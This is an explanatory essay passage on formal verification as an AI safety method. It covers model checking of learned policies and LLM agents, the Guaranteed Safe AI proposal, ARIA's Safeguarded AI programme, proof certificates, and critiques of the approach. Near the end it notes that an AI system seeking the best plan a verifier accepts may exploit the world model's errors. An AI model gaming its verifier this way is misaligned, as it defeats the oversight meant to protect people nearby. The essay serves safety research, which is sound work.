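If the environment has discrete states, a checker can run the network instead of analysing its neurons. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that does this. The environment is a *Markov decision process*, a model in which each action can have several results with known probabilities. COOL-MC runs the network on the start state to get an action, adds every state that this action can lead to, and repeats the process for each added state until there are no new ones. It ignores the actions that the network does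 not choose.

The result is a *Markov chain*, in which only chance determines the next state. The model checker Storm then calculates, for example, the probability that the system ever reaches a bad state. Storm can also examine the chain while building it and explore only the parts most relevant to the property, as *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) explains.

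Checking only the states that the policy can reach can save a lot of work. Suppose the warehouse's five parcels start in known places, the three doors open and close at random, and the policy always delivers the parcels one at a time in the same order. The parcels then have only 11 possible arrangements, because each delivery adds two to the starting arrangement, one with the parcel on the tray and one with it on the packing table. With 100 robot positions and eight combinations of open and closed doors, the policy can reach at most 8,800 of the 2.56 billion states. But if the check has to cover every starting arrangement of the parcels, it must start from 3.2 million arrangements instead of one.

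The network's size hardly matters, since the tool uses only the network's output for each state. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) extends the method to policies that choose actions at random. Such a policy can reach more states, because the chain has to include every action with a nonzero probability. The method requires discrete states and actions, and a memoryless policy, which chooses each action from the current state alone.

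Kolly and Segerie wrote in 2023 that model checking for learned agents was limited to simple environments, and they were unsure whether it could scale up within a few years. A more recent application, *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026), uses a model of intensive-care treatment with only hundreds of states, which Storm can check directly without first fixing a policy. COOL-MC mainly adds automatic labeling of the states and help with explaining the policy, for example by measuring how much the probability of survival falls if the policy loses one of its inputs. This example shows that the method is useful for small models but provides little evidence about large ones.

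### Transformers with two or three layers

Language models are transformers, which multiply together values that all depend on the input. Even when the set of active neurons is fixed, the network is still not linear, so splitting on ReLUs is not enough.

The vision transformers in VNN-COMP are much simpler than those in ordinary use. The benchmark's designers cut them to two or three layers and replaced one standard operation with an easier one. The networks classify only about 60 per cent of their test images correctly. For each of 200 images, the task was to prove that the classification stays the same if every pixel value changes by at most 1/255 of its full range, and α,β-CROWN succeeded for 125. A language model with 7 billion parameters is roughly 100,000 times larger than these networks.

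The sentence classifiers in the same competition avoid the problem by leaving the transformer out. One, for example, detects when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, which a network with 128 hidden neurons then classifies. The proof covers only the small network. It shows that every point in a box around a sentence and its known paraphrases gets the same class, but a new paraphrase may lie outside the box.

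### An agent's history as its state

*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) treats a language model as a policy, just as COOL-MC treats a trained network. A prompt describes the current state, the model outputs an action, and the tool builds the possible next states. The model must always produce the same output for the same prompt. The open models in the experiments performed worse than policies from ordinary reinforcement learning, but the tool can check newer models in the same way.

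Each state requires one call to the language model. At one call per second, the 8,800 states of the warehouse example would take about two and a half hours, and all 2.56 billion states would take 81 years.

Real agents usually remember what they have done. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) formally defines the state of a language-model agent as its entire previous interaction, and an action as a piece of text, such as a code edit or a tool call. If each step could add only one of ten results, 30 steps would give 10³⁰ histories. A table of visited states doesn't reduce the search, because two different histories are always different states, even if they leave the world outside the agent the same.

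Checkers for such agents therefore use a much coarser model. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes a state that can record the stage of the task, the agent's memory, its previous tool calls, and facts such as whether the user has logged in, whether personal data has been exposed and whether the agent has exceeded its budget. Some systems build this model from the agent's own plans, which limits the check to what those plans contain. Others use a model written in advance and let the language model make any choice the workflow allows. The tool AgentProof checks safety rules along the paths through such a workflow.

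If a model of a customer-service agent records only three yes-or-no facts and which of 12 workflow stages the agent is in, it has at most 12 × 2³ = 96 states. A model checker can easily prove that the agent never reveals personal data before the user has logged in. If the model allows every choice the agent could make at each stage, the proof doesn't depend on which ones the language model picks, so it remains valid when the company replaces the language model.

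The 96 states do not include the text the agent writes. A separate program has to recognise personal data in a message and either block the message or record that the agent has exposed the data. If that program overlooks a customer's address because the agent paraphrased it, the address leaks even though the proof about the workflow is correct.

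## Guaranteed safe AI: a proposal that depends on model checking at scale

A proof about a customer-service agent's workflow does not cover how the agent's messages affect the people who read them. *Guaranteed safe AI* is a proposal to include such effects in the model, and to let a powerful AI system act only if a verifier can show that the results will be acceptable. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) introduced the name in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Its 17 authors include Steve Omohundro, Max Tegmark and Clark Barrett, who helped develop Reluplex.

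### World model, specification and verifier

The proposal has three components. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs change its surroundings. The *safety specification* describes which changes are acceptable. The *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or that the probability of a violation is below some limit.

In a warehouse, for example, the specification might limit the chance that a robot hits a person during a shift to one in a million. The world model would have to include people, braking distances and faulty sensors, none of which appear in the model with 2.56 billion states. The AI system would propose a plan, and the verifier would either prove that the plan meets the limit or reject it.

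Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible versions of each component by how much safety they would provide.

| Component | Levels | A weak version | A strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0 to 5 | a trained simulator that nobody can inspect (1) | a model with a proof that it soundly simplifies the laws of physics (4) |
| Specification | 0 to 7 | a rule in ordinary language that another AI system interprets (2) | hand-written formal rules that cover safety comprehensively (6) |
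| Verifier | 0 to 10 | a standard set of tests (2) | a proven upper limit on the probability of failure (9) |

The guaranteed safe AI proposal treats a verifier at level 8 or higher as necessary for strong guarantees. At level 8, a check that stops early still shows how much of the state space it has not covered.

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a model that allows a set of possible behaviours for each person without predicting which one will occur. The verifier must then prove safety for all of them, and the state space grows quickly. Ten people who can each stand at any of 100 positions multiply the number of states by 10²⁰.

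### The Model-Checking Feasibility Hypothesis

Dalrymple had earlier proposed a more ambitious plan, the Open Agency Architecture. Kolly and Segerie explained it in 2023 and listed its assumptions. The *Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis* is that people can build a simulation accurate enough that behaviour that is safe in it will also be safe in reality. The *Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis* is that they can find a set of requirements that rules out catastrophic behaviour without having to capture everything people value. The *Model-Checking Feasibility Hypothesis* is that a mostly automatic check can prove bounds on how well a trained policy meets those requirements.

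On this last hypothesis, Kolly and Segerie doubted that checks of trained agents would soon scale beyond simple environments. They cited rapid progress in verifying neural networks, but it mostly involved single decisions, whereas agents act over many steps.

The plan required an enormous increase in scale. Language models would draw on about two million scientific papers to write the world model, and people would check the model line by line. A high-level policy would run for perhaps a week at a time and train narrower agents for tasks lasting about a minute. Dalrymple expected the whole project to cost less than the Large Hadron Collider.

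One proposed experiment would have tested whether AI could make the check faster. Researchers would have recorded the choices that a model checker such as Storm makes by rule of thumb, trained a language model to imitate them, and then rewarded it for solving problems. If the language model only decides where to search first, its mistakes can slow the check down but cannot make the checker accept an unsafe policy.

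A better search order mainly helps to find violations, because a proof by search has to cover every reachable state regardless of order. A language model would save more work by guessing an inductive invariant, such as "if the robot is in the doorway, the door is open".

One of the two authors later reviewed the plan and found no progress on this experiment or on a planned toy world based on the video game Super Mario. The lack of prototypes was the main reason this author did not recommend more such approaches to policymakers.

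### From a gatekeeper to a toolkit

By then Dalrymple was directing a programme called Safeguarded AI at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of research. The programme has a budget of £59 million, according to ARIA's web page *Safeguarded AI*. The original 2024 plan had three parts: modelling tools, machine-learning systems that could use them, and applications. It was meant to show that advanced AI could be useful under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifying "gatekeeper".

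The machine-learning part ended in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that each of the last four or five leading models was more capable than he had expected, and that he now thinks many of the abilities his programme wanted to develop will soon arrive anyway. ARIA later dropped a planned funding call for applications that control physical processes, and gave priority to cybersecurity.

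Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, published a new programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. Under this thesis, the £18 million once meant for machine learning goes to tools. Ammann considers timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than before and wants to make society more resilient instead.

The thesis allows models that the methods in the earlier sections cannot handle. A state space can be infinite, continuous or even infinite-dimensional, as long as it is *σ-compact*, which roughly means that countably many bounded pieces cover the whole space. The number line is σ-compact, for example, because the intervals from −1 to 1, −2 to 2 and so on cover it. A model with such a state space can describe the voltages in a power grid exactly, but an exhaustive search through its states would never end, and reachability can be undecidable, as it is for hybrid automata.

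Ammann accepts that some direct proofs "may not be tractable". Her examples are proving that a neural network keeps a power grid stable and that a complex concurrent program preserves its invariants in every possible order of execution. She therefore relies on AI systems to find certificates and a small, trusted program to check them. The toolkit would store each certificate with its model and return counterexamples to the AI system when a certificate fails.

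Cybersecurity is a much better-defined target than a simulation of the world. A program and the rules of its language already give an exact model of what the program computes, though not of the hardware it runs on. Dalrymple suggests demonstrating the approach with a formally verified firewall for infrastructure that communicates over the internet. An American programme, HACMS, had shown that verified software, including software on a helicopter, could withstand sustained attacks by expert testers. But Ammann notes that proving such systems correct has scaled poorly with their size, and she hopes AI can change this.

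A funding call open until 1 July 2026 asked teams either to build and verify security-critical components or to attack them. Work from the earlier phase continues. ARIA describes a team that interviewed more than 80 professionals about pharmaceutical supply chains, modelled the processes mathematically, and is now developing AI tools with industrial partners. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

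### A certificate for infinitely many states

Suppose a warehouse starts with 20 spare crates. Each day it gains one with probability 2/3 and loses one with probability 1/3. Storage is unlimited, so the model has infinitely many states. The specification limits the probability that the warehouse *ever* runs out of crates to one in a million.

A certificate can prove this. It assigns the value W(n) = (1/2)ⁿ to the state with n crates. The average value on the next day is

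1/3 × (1/2)ⁿ⁻¹ + 2/3 × (1/2)ⁿ⁺¹ = (1/2)ⁿ,

so the average never rises. W is never negative, and it reaches 1 if the crates run out. If that happened with a probability above (1/2)²⁰, those cases alone would raise the average above its starting value of (1/2)²⁰. The probability is therefore at most (1/2)²⁰, or one in 1,048,576.

This proof covers every future day, and checking it takes one line of algebra. A function whose average never rises is called a *supermartingale*, and Ammann lists supermartingale certificates among those the toolkit should support.

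*Lyapunov functions*, another kind on her list, show that a system settles down. For the robot whose speed is set by three neurons, the distance beyond the 1-metre mark is such a function, because it shrinks with every decision. Starting 7 metres from the obstacle, the robot is within 10 centimetres of the mark after eight decisions, or four seconds. The robot's invariant shows only that it never hits the obstacle, not that it gets this close.

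For more complicated systems, people may be unable to write down a suitable formula. A trained neural network can then serve as the certificate, as in the cersyve benchmark, but tools have so far checked such certificates mainly for small systems.

### Which claims have short certificates

Dalrymple and colleagues say that finding a proof is much harder than checking one, just as finding a needle in a haystack is much harder than checking that it is a needle. A few hundred lines of code are enough to check a formal proof, but the proof may be too long to write down. In the table, a certificate is "short" if its length is polynomial in the length of the problem's description and a computer can check it in polynomial time.

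| Claim | Complexity | Does every true claim have a short certificate? |
|---|---|---|
| The system can violate the property within a written-out number of steps | NP-complete | yes, the violating run |
| A neural network never breaks a rule in a single decision | coNP-complete | only if NP equals coNP |
| A fixed sequence of actions is safe despite uncertainty | coNP-complete | only if NP equals coNP |
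| A system of components is safe forever | PSPACE-complete | only if NP equals PSPACE |
| A robot without sensors has a plan that is certain to succeed | EXPSPACE-complete | no |
| A program with unbounded memory is safe | undecidable | no |

The "no" for the robot without sensors is proven without relying on any conjecture. If every such claim had a short certificate, a program could try all possible certificates one after another, reusing the same memory. The problem would then be in PSPACE, but it is EXPSPACE-complete, and EXPSPACE-complete problems are provably outside PSPACE.

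The certificates in Ammann's thesis do not have to be short in this sense. Checking one can take longer than finding it, as happened in the hardware competition. Many useful systems have certificates that take less computation to check than to find, but no theorem guarantees this for all of them.

### What AI-guided search can change

An AI system that searches for certificates is an algorithm, so the hardness theorems apply to it. Unless P equals NP, it cannot always find a short certificate in polynomial time, even when one exists.

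An AI system may still be very useful, because practical proofs often depend on a good idea, such as noticing that powers of 1/2 fit the crate problem or that a driver's two packet counters are always equal. The AI can try thousands of such ideas while a checker rejects the wrong ones. In the interview with ARIA, Dalrymple adds that the checker's verdicts would be good training feedback, because a proof has to cover all cases and is harder to fake than a pass on a set of tests.

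If a controller has no manageable certificate, AI systems can also change what needs proving by proposing a different controller. This fits Omohundro's argument for designing systems to be verifiable. However, the approach is limited to parts that engineers can redesign, such as a door controller, which excludes the people in the aisles.

Questions about a simple world model can still be hard to answer. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays chess well, so an understandable world model may be easier to write than an understandable policy. Yet Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that deciding whether a player can force a win in chess on an n-by-n board is EXPTIME-complete.

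Hatfield-Dodds (2024) maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool that tests software on randomly generated inputs, and he values formal verification as one method among several. But in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he objects to verifying the AI systems themselves, because even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than formal tools can usefully handle. A proof that treats the model's rounded numbers as exact also may not hold for the model that actually runs.

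This is a strong objection to any proposal that requires a proof about everything a language model might do. It is weaker against a verifier that checks one plan at a time, because Dalrymple and colleagues do not require anyone to understand the system that produced the plan. The computation needed then depends on the plan and the world model, not on how many parameters the system has.

The verifier can also check just a short part of the plan at a time. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes pairing an advanced controller, which may be impossible to understand, with a simple backup controller. Before each command, the verifier checks only that the backup could still bring the system to safety afterwards.

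For example, suppose a robot drives at 2 metres per second and needs 1 metre to brake. It covers 1 metre in half a second, so the verifier lets it continue for half a second only if the next 2 metres are clear. The verifier repeats this check before every command, so the length of the robot's overall plan does not matter. An engineer still has to prove that the backup works wherever it may have to take over. Braking is usually enough for a slow warehouse robot, but Dalrymple and colleagues note that switching off a self-driving car's controller in traffic would be unsafe.

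### Contracts between separately verified parts

A large system may be easier to verify in parts. Suppose ten robots, each with 100 possible positions, share a doorway, and a traffic controller reserves it for one robot at a time. The controller has 11 states, because the doorway is either free or reserved for one of the ten robots. The robots and controller together have 11 × 100¹⁰, or about 10²¹, global states.

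An engineer can instead write a *contract* for each part, which lists what it may assume about the others and what it must guarantee:

- Each robot enters the doorway only while it holds the reservation, and gives the reservation back only after leaving.
- The controller never gives the reservation to a second robot until the first has given it back.

If all the parts keep their contracts, two robots are never in the doorway at once. A checker can examine each part separately, which takes 200 states for each of the ten robots (100 positions, with or without the reservation) and 11 for the controller, or 2,011 in total.

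Each part relies on the others, but for safety properties, induction over time keeps the reasoning from being circular. All the parts keep their contracts at the start, and each keeps its contract in the next step if all of them have kept theirs so far. Liveness properties need more care. Suppose two robots at a door each guarantee "if the other robot eventually moves, I will too". Without breaking their contracts, both can wait forever and never get through the door.

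Contracts save work only if they are much simpler than the parts they describe. In the Turing machine made of automata, a useful contract for one cell might have to describe most of the computation. Many AI components have no formal specification. For example, it is hard to define formally what counts as a pedestrian in a camera image, even if the requirement for the whole car is clear. Dalrymple and colleagues cite methods that automatically search for a suitable way to divide a system into parts and for contracts between them.

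Contracts that involve probabilities also need to state how failures are related. If 1,000 parts each have at most a one-in-a-million chance of failing on a given day, the chance that any of them fails that day is at most one in 1,000. Redundant parts can lower the risk. If two sensors each have a one-in-1,000 chance of failing and their failures are independent, the chance that both fail is one in a million. If they share a power supply, the chance that both fail could be close to one in 1,000.

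### When the world model is wrong

Faster computers and better search cannot correct a wrong model. In the crate example, suppose the daily probability of losing a crate is really 0.4 instead of 1/3. The probability of ever running out is then (2/3)²⁰, or about one in 3,300. That is more than 300 times the proven limit, even though the algebra was correct.

Errors also accumulate over time. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model that is wrong with probability at most ε in each step. If a plan is provably safe in the model for n steps, it is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in 10,000, this bound is 99 per cent for 100 steps, 90 per cent for 1,000 and 37 per cent for 10,000. A certificate that covers every horizon avoids the extra computation of checking more steps, but the bound still falls as the number of steps grows.

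In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that adequate models of the most serious AI threats are out of reach in the near term. One of his examples is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers verified properties of its software, but they had no proof that the lander would touch down safely. Mars missions have failed about half the time, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20 per cent of the risk to software. By these figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 per cent.

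Biology is harder still, because proving that a DNA synthesis machine can never produce anything harmful would require predicting what new sequences do in a human body. Dickson notes that a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Someone would also have to measure the body's starting state. A map of a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes, so a whole brain at the same resolution would need about 1.4 million petabytes.

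Dickson expects AI to help with proofs but sees much less evidence that it will soon help with modelling and specification. The rapid progress that led ARIA to change its plan weakens the argument that AI's help will come too late, but improving at mathematics and programming does not give AI the missing measurements of the human body.

Hatfield-Dodds raises the related objection that someone still has to show that the world model matches reality closely enough. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit. Explicit assumptions are easier to examine, and a single model can be used to check many plans. However, an AI system that searches for the best plan the verifier will accept may exploit the model's mistakes.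 For example, if the model omits the fact that robots brake badly on wet floors, the system may choose a route across a wet floor because it is the fastest one the verifier accepts.

They also argue that if AI systems can plan reliably enough to be dangerous, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. That does not quite follow, because a dangerous system needs to predict the results of only one successful plan, whereas the verifier's model has to cover everything that could go wrong with any plan the verifier approves.

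The best reply is that a model does not need to be exact. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, which can be correct without specifying the exact temperature. Similarly, the crate model could allow the daily probability of a loss to be anything up to 0.4 and to change from day to day. The certificate W(n) = (2/3)ⁿ then proves a limit of about one in 3,300 for all these cases. This limit is weaker but more trustworthy, although it still fails if the probability can rise to 0.45.

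The same response applies this idea to viruses. It argues that a checker could show that a virus cannot infect people without simulating a whole body. The checker would compare each of the virus's proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it enter a cell. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

The method avoids the simulation that Dickson considers necessary, but it depends on a complete list of surface proteins and reliable predictions of how they interact. It also covers only one route to harm. Dickson mentions another, using the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a harmful sequence directly into human cells. Dalrymple and colleagues also make a more modest proposal, a machine that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. If the specification is a fixed list of sequences, the proof requires little biology, but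 it does not cover new pathogens.

A runtime monitor can add protection by comparing the model's predictions with what happens and switching to the backup controller when they disagree. This works if the disagreement appears early enough for the backup to prevent harm.

Even a correct proof about an accurate model has to apply to the actual machine. Dickson points out that a buyer cannot easily tell whether a machine matches the one in the proof or contains a hidden back door. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests cryptographic authentication and secure hardware. The hardware also needs protection, because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the systems' chips.

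*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* also accepts that the approach does not suit every kind of AI system. The approach works best where the science is well understood and chaotic effects do not dominate, as in power grids and supply chains. It is less suitable where outcomes depend on particular people's decisions. It is also not a promising way to make chatbots safe, because there seems to be no practical way to specify formally what counts as safe in open-ended conversation.
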